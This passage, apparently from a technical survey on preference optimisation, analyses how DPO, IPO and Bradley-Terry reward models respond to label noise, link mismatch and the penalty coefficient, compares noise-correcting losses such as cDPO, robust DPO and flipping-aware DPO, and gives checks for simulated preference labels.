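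This limit makes IPO lose information about large gaps. At $k=3$, it treats AC and AD almost alike, although their gold gaps are 1.1 and 2.5. With several responses and all pairs compared equally often, each log-ratio gap becomes the difference between the two responses' average win rates, divided by $\tau$. (The average counts a comparison of a response with itself as half a win.) For AC at $k=1$, this gives 2.2 instead of 2.5. With hard labels on all six pairs, the average win rates of A, B, C and D are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The log-ratio gaps between neighbours are then all 2.5, so IPO learns only the ranks.

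Azar and colleagues object that DPO rewards small gains in win probability near certainty as much as large gains near 50%. For example, going from 0.99 to 0.997 adds about the same amount to the log-odds as going from 0.5 to 0.75. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal. If the goal is to win more comparisons, this is a poor use of a limited divergence from the reference model. But in a simulation with a known gold reward and a logistic link, the log-odds are the scaled gold gap, so it is correct to treat the two improvements as equal.

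In one example from Azar and colleagues, one of four responses beats each of the others 75% of the time. A second response beats one of the others 99% of the time but wins only 25% of its comparisons with the remaining two. They report that at a coefficient of 0.1, IPO favours the first response and DPO favours the second. If every pair appears equally often, the DPO result cannot be the optimum. At the optimum, the derivative of the loss is zero, so each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and the response with the highest average win rate must get the highest score. The first response averages 75% and the second about 50%. Uneven sampling or unfinished training could explain the reported result.

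IPO can also leave a poor ranking from the reference model in place. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that reaching zero IPO loss shifts each pair's log-ratio by only a fixed margin of $\frac{1}{2\tau}$. Suppose the reference model writes the worse response 1,000 times as often as the better one, a difference of 6.9 in log-probability. With hard labels and $\tau=0.1$, IPO reduces this difference by 5, so the worse response is still 6.7 times as likely. A DPO policy with a finite optimum has the same limitation, but at $\beta=0.1$ and $k=1$ its gap of 11 for AC would reverse the order.

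IPO also does not control the probability of responses that are missing from the data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives an example in which the loss fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of two compared responses and does not constrain the probability of a third. If the reference model almost never writes the third response, an IPO policy's KL divergence from it can be arbitrarily large.

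### When the order is enough

Losing the size of the gaps may not matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model for choosing good responses only needs to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. For any two responses with different gold rewards, the learned scores must satisfy

$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

This condition holds for any strictly increasing transformation of the gold reward, and it is enough for picking the best of several samples.

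If only the order of responses matters, a model doesn't need pairs in its loss either. Sun and colleagues train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison, and use the log-odds of winning as its score. In the running example with $k=1$ and equally frequent comparisons, A, B, C and D have a 79%, 58%, 49% and 14% chance of beating a random rival, so their scores are 1.31, 0.31, −0.03 and −1.79. The order is correct, but the gap between A and B is 1.0 instead of 0.8, and the gap between C and D is 1.8 instead of 1.4.

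The formal guarantee that links agreement with noisy labels to the gold order is weaker than the general argument, because it requires the model to agree with more than 85% of new labels. No model can agree with the labels more often than the gold reward does, so the guarantee cannot apply when more than 15% of the labels are wrong. In Sun and colleagues' default setting, about 30% are wrong.

The guarantee for the logistic loss is different. Wills and colleagues measure how often the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other response's is higher under a DPO policy than under the reference model. If the policy's expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by $e$, this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt{2e}$. The bound is loose, since an excess loss of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 14 percentage points, and guaranteeing a shortfall of at most one point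 would require an excess loss of at most 0.00005.

The order of the responses is not enough for several uses, including comparing policies by average reward and deciding which prompts to improve at the expense of others. For example, if one policy returns A half the time and D the other half, and another always returns C, their average gold rewards are 0.75 and 0.9, so the second is better. A reward model that scores the four responses 4, 3, 2 and 1 ranks them perfectly, but its average score is 2.5 for the first policy and 2 for the second. The same problem arises between prompts, where a small improvement on one may come with a large loss on another.

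Learned rewards must be on the same scale before they are added. If an experimenter trains a helpfulness model on labels with a slope of 1 and a safety model on labels with a slope of 3, the models output $r_{\text{help}}$ and $3\,r_{\text{safe}}$, so a simple sum gives safety three times the intended weight. In a simulation, where the slopes are known, dividing each output by its slope corrects this, but with hard labels the experimenter has no known factor to divide by.

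In tasks with several steps, a model that only ranks individual steps correctly can still rank the totals incorrectly. But multiplying the reward for every step by the same constant does no harm if there is no penalty. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* uses this when it fits a probabilistic preference model to hard labels in small delivery tasks. The model can imitate error-free choices by scaling up its reward, which doesn't change the best route.

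Penalised training needs even the overall scale. A reward model with an accidental scale makes the penalty coefficient accidental as well.

### When the fitted link is not the generating link

If the labels follow another link $F$ but the reward model assumes the logistic one, the best-fitting gap for a single pair is

$$\log\frac{F(k\Delta)}{1-F(k\Delta)}.$$

The table shows this gap for several ways of generating labels. As before, the probit and Cauchy links match the logistic near zero. The mixture uses a slope of 0.5 for half the labels and 1.5 for the other half.

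| Gap with a logistic link | Probit | Mixture of slopes | Logistic with 10% flips | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 4.66 | 2.74 | 2.05 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 8.46 | 3.72 | 2.17 | 2.64 |

On pairs with large reward gaps, probit labels contain fewer mistakes than logistic labels, so the logistic model overestimates those gaps. The other three kinds of label contain more mistakes on these pairs, so the model underestimates the gaps. For a single pair, the model always preserves the order of the two responses.

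With several pairs, there may be no single set of scores that fits every pair, as in the earlier example of three responses with 10% flips. The learned scores then depend on which pairs the dataset contains.

Suppose responses A, B, C and D have gold rewards of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, and the labels have a slope of 1 with 10% flips. The experimenter compares only A with D, B with C, and C with D. With D's score set to 0, the model scores A at 2.05 and C at 1.41. It scores B 1.12 higher than C, at 2.53, and so ranks B above A, even with unlimited labels. If every pair appeared equally often, this reversal could not happen, because the better response would also win more comparisons overall.

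An experimenter who knows the link can use it in the loss by replacing $-\log\sigma$ with $-\log F$. Kruzhilov describes this for DPO, where the loss becomes $-\log F(\beta g_\theta)$. This change removes the mismatch but can make training more sensitive to individual labels. When a label contradicts a predicted scaled gap of 10, the logistic loss is 10, while the matched probit loss is 20. For large contradictions, the logistic loss grows in proportion to the gap, and the probit loss grows roughly with its square. A probit loss is therefore a poor choice when some labels are also flipped, unless the loss accounts for the flips.

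### How far training moves the policy

In the ideal case, a smaller $\beta$ always produces a policy further from the reference model. Real training stops before the optimum, and $\beta$ also affects how quickly the policy moves towards it. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the log-ratio gap is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g_\theta),$$

which is $-\beta/2$ at the start, when $g_\theta=0$. With plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, reducing $\beta$ by a factor of ten makes the first step ten times smaller.

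Kruzhilov models a training run as stopping when the size of this derivative falls below some tolerance $c$, which stands for gradient noise, a falling learning rate and limited training time. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta g)=c$ and solving for the gap gives

$$g_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{c}-1\Big) \qquad \text{for } \beta > 2c.$$

If $\beta$ is below $2c$, the derivative is too small at the start, so the policy barely moves. The gap is largest at $\beta \approx 4.6\,c$ and shrinks as $\beta$ grows further.

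He tested this on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, by training a 4-billion-parameter model five times at each of several settings. With the smallest coefficients, the policy stayed close to the reference model. The KL divergence reached 0.83 per token at $\beta=0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$. At the ideal optimum, the log-ratio gaps would have been five times as large at 0.002 as at 0.01.

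Kruzhilov estimates a tolerance of about 0.0006 from a denser set of coefficients. With that tolerance, the formula puts the peak near $\beta=0.0028$ and gives stopping gaps of about 425 at $\beta=0.002$ and 275 at $\beta=0.01$, a ratio of 1.5. The measured divergences have the same ratio. This is encouraging but not an independent test, because the tolerance comes from the same experiment and divergence need not be proportional to the gap.

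Most developers train with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so the factor $\beta$ largely cancels. Kruzhilov calculates that it cancels almost completely at the usual values of 0.01 to 0.2. The cancellation fails when $\beta$ is extremely small. On UltraFeedback, policies trained with AdamW at $\beta=10^{-6}$ or below stayed near the reference model, while one trained at $\beta=0.001$ clearly learned.

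The DPO loss is also a poor guide for comparing values of $\beta$, because it depends only on the product $\beta g_\theta$. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov combined $\beta=0.01$ with a learning rate of 0.001, and $\beta=0.02$ with half that rate. The validation losses were almost identical, but the KL divergences differed by a factor of about three and the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by about 14 percentage points. Dividing the loss by $\beta$ and subtracting a constant makes such differences visible, and the size of the first step no longer depends on $\beta$. The optimum stays the same, and Kruzhilov doesn't claim that this change improves on ordinary DPO with a well-chosen learning rate. All his experiments trained small add-on weight matrices in models of at most 4 billion parameters.

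Training a shared network also changes the probabilities of individual responses in ways the ideal optimum does not describe. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove that if each response moved independently, a gradient step would raise its probability exactly when its true chance of winning exceeded the policy's prediction. In their experiment with a single pair, the preferred response became more likely and the other less likely, as predicted, but a response similar in meaning to the preferred one also became more likely. With many pairs, the probabilities of many preferred responses fell. The log-ratio gap in a pair can still grow when this happens, if the probability of the other response falls by a larger factor.

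Varying the labelling slope $k$ in a simulation can change both the ideal policy and the speed of training. Labels with $k=1$ and a coefficient of $\beta=0.1$ have the same ideal policy as labels with $k=3$ and $\beta=0.3$, because $\beta/k$ is the same. But at the start of training, the derivative averaged over the labels has size $\beta(p-\tfrac12)$. For AC, this is 0.025 in the first case and 0.139 in the second, so plain gradient descent initially moves 5.6 times as fast. If $k$ rises from 1 to 3 while $\beta$ stays at 0.1, the initial speed nearly doubles and the ideal log-ratio gap triples. A study of label noise should therefore keep $\beta/k$ constant and tune the learning rate separately at each slope. Otherwise, a difference between two trained policies may come from the strength of the penalty or the speed of training instead of the number of wrong labels.

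## Effects of label noise on trained models, and losses that correct for it

A trained model is often more accurate than the labels it learned from, because wrong labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. This averaging works less well as the share of wrong labels approaches 50%, where the labels carry no information about which response is better. The damage from ten more percentage points of noise therefore depends on how much noise there already is.

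### Win rates at rising noise levels

Gao, Alon and Metzler used DPO to train a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising forum posts and replying as a helpful assistant. They raised the share of wrong labels in steps of five percentage points up to 50%. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the gold reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting model's.

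When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Policies trained with 45% wrong labels still beat the starting model more than half the time, but those trained on random labels did worse than it.

The abstract mentions only the steepest figure, a 30-point loss for a ten-point increase in noise. That figure applies only near 50% noise, which is above most published estimates for human preference data, but later work repeats it without the range. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a general reason to worry about flipped labels.

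Stronger regularisation did not solve the problem. Raising the DPO coefficient generally did not help and sometimes lowered the win rate. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly made results worse.

The earlier filter, which removes close pairs, worked better when the errors depended on the reward gap. Gao, Alon and Metzler kept only pairs for which the gold reward implied a preference probability above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, removed more than half the pairs and still raised the win rate for labels with logistic or Gaussian noise. It did not help with random flips, and a threshold of 0.99 left too little data whatever the type of noise. The filter used the gold reward, so it would probably help less in a project that has to estimate the gaps.

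### Why the first wrong labels do little damage

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) explains this pattern for a simple kind of preference data. The model reads a statement and learns to prefer one of two short answers, depending on whether the statement expresses a certain behaviour. The two answers are the same for every statement, so the task amounts to sorting statements into two groups.

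Suppose only the model's last layer learns. The first training step then moves it in the direction of the difference between the mean embeddings of the two labelled groups. Call the true means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$. If the groups are equally large and a share $\varepsilon$ of each has the wrong label, the difference becomes

$$\big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-\big] - \big[(1-\varepsilon)\mu_- + \varepsilon\mu_+\big] = (1-2\varepsilon)(\mu_+-\mu_-).$$

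On average, label flips shorten this vector without changing its direction, so the boundary between the groups stays in the same place. Only sampling error changes the direction, and it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ examples. Keeping the same accuracy therefore requires a number of examples proportional to $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, the same factor as for a majority vote.

The argument applies to DPO, IPO and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration). SLiC's loss is $\max(0, 1-\beta g_\theta)$, where $g_\theta$ is the log-ratio gap. All three losses fall as the gap rises from zero, so their first steps point in the same direction.

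The formal theorem describes each group as a cluster of points on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, with a number $\gamma$ for how tightly the points cluster. Early in training, and with high probability, the error on new examples is at most

$$c\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\Big) \quad\text{for every}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}.$$

The error bound does not contain $\varepsilon$, so noise within the permitted range does not raise the bound. More data and tighter clusters widen that range.

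The theorem's constants are too large for it to predict how much noise a real dataset tolerates. Together, its conditions require the angle between the two means to be at least 157 degrees and $N$ to exceed 26 billion. Im and Li's measurements imply an angle of only about 8 degrees for the better separated of their two main datasets, if all the measurements use the same scale. The theorem is more useful as a guide to how noise tolerance changes with the data.

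A separate symmetry argument explains the steep fall in accuracy near 50% flips. Flipping labels with probability $1-\varepsilon$ produces the opposite labels from flipping them with probability $\varepsilon$, and models trained on opposite labels make opposite predictions. The expected error $R$ therefore satisfies $R(\varepsilon) = 1 - R(1-\varepsilon)$, so it must equal one half at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and the curve is nearly straight around that point. A model that is still almost perfect at 30% flips must lose nearly 50 points of accuracy between 30% and 50%.

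A majority vote shows the same shape. The table gives its accuracy when each vote is wrong with the stated probability:

| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 3 votes | 100% | 97% | 90% | 78% | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| 25 votes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 85% | 69% | 50% |

With 25 votes, accuracy falls by two points over the first 30 points of noise and by 35 over the last ten. A model behaves like the bottom row when it can pool many similar examples, and like the top row when it has to treat each pair almost in isolation.

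### Flips and random draws on Llama-3.1-8B

Im and Li tested these predictions by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs with each of the three losses. They used two datasets, one on the desire to remove safety precautions and one on willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). The distance between the two groups' mean embeddings was 5.1 in the first dataset and 18.3 in the second. They raised the noise rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five percentage points, with ten runs at each setting.

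They produced the noise either by flipping labels at random or by drawing them from a logistic link, using a linear classifier trained on the whole dataset as the gold reward. For the second method, they searched for the temperature that gave each target error rate to within 0.1 percentage points. A rate of 20% required a temperature of 3.7 for safety precautions and 20.3 for acausal trades, because the gold reward gaps were larger in the second dataset.

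Accuracy on the well-separated behaviour stayed close to its noise-free level over a wide range of noise rates, then dropped steeply to 50%. On the other behaviour, the decline became almost linear much sooner. The pattern held for all three losses, and for random draws as well as flips.

Separation also depends on the model. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B had the largest distance between the groups on both behaviours and was the most robust to flipped labels, while the smaller Llama-3.2-3B had the smallest distance and was the least robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and, if it is small, considering a noise-correcting loss.

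### Reward models trained on noisy comparisons

Sun and colleagues varied annotation quality when training reward models instead of policies. They combined six language models, two datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six slopes (giving 5% to 38% wrong labels), four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds, for a total of 12,960 runs. For the main comparison, they trained on 40,000 labels, let each reward model pick the best of 500 responses, and measured the improvement in gold reward.

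When fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, Bradley-Terry reward models gave a larger improvement than classifiers that predict whether a single response won its comparison. At higher error rates, the Bradley-Terry models' performance fell more than the classifiers'. With a slope of 1, the classifiers also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 labels. Sun and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but a mismatch between loss and noise cannot explain the result, because all the errors came from the logistic link that the Bradley-Terry loss assumes. Although this loss has the right optimum with unlimited data, another method can do better with 40,000 noisy labels.

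The same study shows how much the gaps matter at a fixed slope. Sun and colleagues scored ten responses to each prompt and, in one test, compared only the two in the middle of the ranking. Reward models trained on these near-ties often failed to identify better responses. Comparing responses to different prompts helped greatly, but it made little difference when each original pair contained the best and worst responses. Cross-prompt pairs also did better when responses were chosen at random, even though the test required choosing among responses to a single prompt.

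In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied labels that also record the strength of a preference. They trained Llama-3.1-8B reward models on HelpSteer2, a human-labeled dataset with seven levels from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). Their loss learns thresholds that divide the predicted reward gap into these levels. They replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn uniformly at random.

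Even a random level has the correct direction three times out of seven. It is a tie once in seven and wrong three times in seven, so replacing half the labels reverses only 21% of the original preferences. The second column below converts each setting into an error rate among the labels that are not ties:

| Labels replaced | Wrong among untied labels | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
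| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 23% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 36% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

The conversion treats the original labels as correct. On RewardBench, the first 36 points of label error lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the next 14 lowered it by 19. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% random labels matches the noise-free result, but this is true only on RM-Bench.

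In another test, they moved labels up or down by one level. Even when they shifted every label, RewardBench accuracy was 0.846. They credit the learned thresholds with absorbing the shifts, but a simpler reason is that a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie and can never reverse it. The shifted runs scored between 0.808 and 0.846 with no clear trend, and each setting had only one run, so differences of a few points in the table may be due to chance.

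### Why reported sensitivities differ

Part of the disagreement comes from expressing noise in different units. "Half the labels are random" means that 50% of labels are wrong if every label is a coin toss, 25% if half are coin tosses, and 21% with the seven levels above. Any comparison between studies should start by converting the noise into a share of reversed preferences.

The harm from reversed labels also depends on the data. It is small when the model can pool many similar examples, as in Im and Li's yes-or-no style of task. Free-text pairs differ in many ways at once, so each reversed label has fewer similar examples to offset it.

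Longer training can make a model more sensitive to noise. Im and Li's theorem covers only early training, when the update still follows the average of all the labels. Later, the pairs that the model already fits contribute almost no gradient, so the wrong labels account for a growing share of it. A large network can then memorise them. In Afsharrad and colleagues' experiment, the fit to the training labels got worse as they added random labels, so five epochs were not enough to memorise them. None of these four studies varied the length of training at a fixed noise level, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

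Errors in the test labels hide part of the damage. If the true accuracy is $a$ and a share $\varepsilon_t$ of test labels are flipped, the measured accuracy is

$$\varepsilon_t + (1-2\varepsilon_t)\,a.$$

When 25% of test labels are flipped, a fall in true accuracy from 90% to 80% is measured as a fall from 70% to 65%. If an experimenter adds the same noise to the training and test sets, even a perfect model's measured accuracy falls ten points for every ten points of noise. Clean validation labels also help the experimenter choose a checkpoint from before the model fits the wrong labels, but a real project may not have clean labels.

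### Label smoothing and robust DPO

Several losses are designed to correct for flipped labels. Let $s$ be the predicted scaled gap in favour of the labelled winner, which is $\beta g_\theta$ for DPO and the difference in scores for a reward model. The ordinary loss is $\ell(s) = -\log\sigma(s)$, and the loss for the opposite label is $\ell(-s) = \ell(s) + s$.

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Mitchell introduced the DPO version in 2023 as conservative DPO, or cDPO:

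$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-s) = \ell(s) + \varepsilon s.$$

For a single label, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(s) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this minimum is at a predicted gap of $s = 2.2$, which is a log-ratio gap of 22 at $\beta = 0.1$. Memorising the training pairs therefore doesn't drive the gap to infinity for any pair, including the wrongly labelled ones.

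The cap doesn't undo the flips. If A always beats D before 10% of the labels are flipped, a model trained on many of the flipped labels without smoothing predicts a 90% chance that A wins. Smoothing lowers this to $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$, as if the flips had been applied a second time. Smoothing protects against overconfidence, so it suits hard labels and small datasets better than experiments that need accurate gap sizes.

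Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the expected effect of the flips instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(s) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(s) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-s)}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(s) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,s.$$

To see that this works, let $s$ now be the predicted gap in favour of the response that won before any flip. The observed label agrees with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and gives a loss of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(s)$. Otherwise the loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}}(-s)$. The average is

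$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(s)-\varepsilon\ell(-s)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-s)-\varepsilon\ell(s)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The terms in $\ell(-s)$ cancel, leaving

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\ell(s) = \ell(s),$$

because $(1-\varepsilon)^2-\varepsilon^2 = 1-2\varepsilon$. The expected loss equals the loss without flips for every value of the model's parameters, provided that $\varepsilon$ is correct and below one half.

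The price is variance. A flip changes the derivative with respect to $s$ by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so flips add a variance of

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

to the derivative for each label:

| Flip rate | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added variance | 0.14 | 0.44 | 1.3 | 6 | 25 | 625 |

Averaging this noise down to the same level takes about 176 times as many labels at a flip rate of 45% as at 10%.

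Robust DPO can also fit wrong labels when each pair has only one label. Its loss has no lower bound, because the term $-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}s$ keeps falling as $s$ grows. A policy that can memorise individual pairs therefore keeps widening every gap, including those with wrong labels. The correction is right on average over many flips, but training uses only one outcome per pair. Robust DPO needs early stopping or enough similar pairs for the flips to average out.

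An incorrect flip rate biases the result. If the observed share of wins is $P$ and the experimenter assumes a flip rate of $\varepsilon'$, robust DPO aims for a preference probability of

$$\frac{P-\varepsilon'}{1-2\varepsilon'}.$$

Suppose A always beats D before flips and the true flip rate is 10%, so the noisy labels favor A with probability $P = 0.9$. If we assume a flip rate of 5%, the corrected target is 0.944, which leaves part of the flips uncorrected. If we assume 20%, the target is 1.17, which is not a valid probability, and the predicted reward gap grows without limit.

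### Flip rates that differ between pairs

Xu and colleagues give every pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ and use the probability of the observed label after a possible flip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(s)+\varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-s)\big].$$

They call the method flipping-aware DPO. They prove that, if the flip probabilities are correct, the loss on flipped data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on the original data. Unlike the robust DPO loss, this loss is bounded. With $\varepsilon_i = 0.1$, it cannot exceed $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.3$, however strongly the label contradicts the model.

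The losses react differently to a surprising label. The table shows how strongly a label pushes the predicted gap towards its winner when $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Model's probability for the observed label | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO | Flipping-aware DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Flipping-aware DPO nearly ignores a label with very low probability under the model, and if $\varepsilon_i$ exceeds one half, it trains towards the opposite label. This helps when the model is right, but if the model has already learned a mistake, training ignores the labels that would correct it.

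Xu and colleagues predict the flip probabilities by logistic regression on the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their implicit rewards. For each quantity, the regression uses the pair's average and absolute difference. Early in training, they use the partly trained policy to help fit the flip model, because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. After that, they alternate between updating the policy and the flip model.

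This procedure has an identification problem. If A beats C in 70% of labels, the cause may be a 75% preference with 10% flips, a 70% preference with no flips, or a certain preference with 30% flips. Distinguishing these explanations from the data requires assumptions about how the flip rate varies with the features. Xu and colleagues prove that the flip model converges when the policy already predicts the unflipped preferences correctly, and their result for the policy assumes correct flip probabilities. Neither result guarantees that both models will be correct when they are learned together.

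Using the reward gap as a feature in the flip model makes it harder to separate flips from the link's ordinary uncertainty, because the link and a flip rate that falls as the gap grows both produce more errors on close pairs. The estimated flip rates can therefore include some of that uncertainty. Simulating labels from the link alone can test for this, since the estimated flip rates should then stay near zero.

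Using a single average flip rate is risky when the real rates vary. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average in place of $\varepsilon$. That expectation is reasonable if the flips are unrelated to the embeddings, but not in the earlier example, where 80% of the labels are flipped on a quarter of the prompts.

### Soft labels, margins and reliability weights

Other losses use information about the strength of a preference. If the experimenter has a soft label $\hat p$, the simplest choice is the cross-entropy loss given earlier. If $\hat p$ is a share of votes that include flips at a known rate, the experimenter can correct the label and keep the ordinary loss. With 10% flips, a vote share of 0.70 becomes $(0.70-0.10)/0.80 = 0.75$. With few votes, the corrected label can fall below 0 or above 1.

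*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* replaces the likelihood of each response with a weighted geometric average of both likelihoods. This multiplies the log-ratio gap $s$ by $2\hat p-1$, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma\big((2\hat p-1)s\big)$ and a pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect on training. The first training step is the same as with cross-entropy, but this loss keeps falling as $s$ grows whenever $\hat p$ exceeds one half. The soft label therefore determines how much a pair counts, but training does not recover the size of the reward gap.

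Margin losses require a larger predicted gap for stronger preferences. Afsharrad and colleagues describe the version from Llama 2, $-\log\sigma(s-m)$, where $s$ is the predicted gap and the margin $m$ ranges from 0 for a negligible preference to 3 for a significant one. This loss assumes that the reported strength is reliable. At the start of training, when $s$ is near 0, the gradient with respect to $s$ has magnitude 0.95 for a margin of 3 and 0.5 for a margin of 0, so a wrong label has almost twice the effect if it is marked as a significant preference rather than a negligible one.

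They compared the margin loss with two alternatives and their own threshold loss. One alternative multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to preference strength, and the other uses soft labels with fixed values such as 0.95 and 0.75. Across the six combinations of three base models and two datasets, the threshold loss had the highest RewardBench average three times, the multiplied loss twice and the soft labels once. These tests used the original human labels without added noise, so they do not show which loss tolerates errors best.

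Reliability weighting multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that is lower for doubtful labels. If the weight depends only on the pair, it does not change the best prediction when that pair is fitted alone, so it cannot remove the bias caused by flipped labels. Weighting helps a model shared across pairs by reducing the influence of noisy parts of the data.

Weights that depend on the label change the optimum. Suppose A beats C 75% of the time, and the experimenter halves the weight of every label that favours C because it contradicts the current model. The effective odds rise from 3 to 6, and the learned reward gap rises from 1.1 to 1.8. The model becomes overconfident because labels that contradict its predictions count for less.

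### When errors come only from the link

These flip corrections do not belong in a simulation that draws its labels from a logistic link without flips. The Bradley-Terry loss already accounts for the lower-scoring response winning some comparisons, and it estimates the gap from how often that happens. In the running example with $k = 1$, 24% of the labels favor the lower-scoring response, yet the ordinary loss recovers every gap exactly with enough data.

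The table shows the gaps that each loss learns from unlimited labels when the experimenter sets $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The true scaled gaps are 1.1 for AC and 2.5 for AD:

| Loss | AC, no flips | AD, no flips | AC, 10% flips | AD, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.10 | 2.50 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Label smoothing | 0.85 | 1.65 | 0.66 | 1.22 |
| Robust or flipping-aware | 1.47 | no limit | 1.10 | 2.50 |

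When no labels are flipped, the robust and flipping-aware losses overestimate both gaps. A beats D in 92.4% of the labels, but with a flip rate of 10% it could win at most 90%, so no finite gap can fit the data at that rate.

Using the overall wrong-label rate as the flip rate does more damage. With $\varepsilon = 0.236$, three of the six pairs have no finite optimum, and the learned gap for AB is 1.8 instead of 0.8. The correct flip rate for these losses is the error rate that remains on pairs with very large reward gaps, where the link itself produces almost no wrong labels.

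## Checking the labels and judging what a simulation shows

A bug in the labelling code can lower a trained model's accuracy just as label noise does, so an experimenter should check the labels before training. The checks below need the private file of gaps, probabilities and random numbers. The worked figures assume 10,000 pairs, Gaussian gaps with a standard deviation of 1, and a logistic link with a slope of 1.66. With these settings, 25% of the labels are wrong.

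### Checks before training

The simplest check is to count the wrong labels. The expected number is 2,500, and its standard deviation is at most $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 43$, so a count more than about 90 away from 2,500 is suspicious. The size of the discrepancy often points to the mistake:

| Wrong labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 0% | The code wrote hard labels instead of sampled ones |
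| 18% | The code multiplied by the slope twice |
| 39% | The code divided by the slope, as if it were a temperature |
| 50% | The labels belong to other pairs, for example after a sort |
| 75% | A sign error reversed every label |

A correct total can hide errors on the wrong pairs. To find them, group the pairs by the size of the scaled gap and compare each group with the link. The last column shows what would happen if the code had reversed 25% of hard labels instead:

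| Size of scaled gap | Pairs | Wrong labels expected from the link | Wrong labels with 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 2,368 | 1,040 | 590 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2,163 | 700 | 540 |
| 1 to 2 | 3,186 | 610 | 800 |
| 2 to 3 | 1,576 | 130 | 390 |
| Above 3 | 707 | 20 | 180 |

Both columns add up to 2,500. The bottom row distinguishes them most clearly, because chance rarely moves the count there more than 9 from the expected 20. A single test of the whole table squares each row's deviation, divides it by the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the pairs in that row, and adds the five results. A correct dataset gives a total above 11 only about one time in twenty.

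The first response should win 50% of the time, give or take one percentage point. If the code puts the higher-scoring response first and omits the swap, the first response wins 75% of the time. Human data can also favour one position. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five judgements for each pair of responses. The combined judgement favoured the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favour what they read last. If simulated labels favour the second response, the stored gaps can be used to find the cause. The fault is in the pairing if the second responses also have higher gold rewards on average, and in the labelling otherwise.

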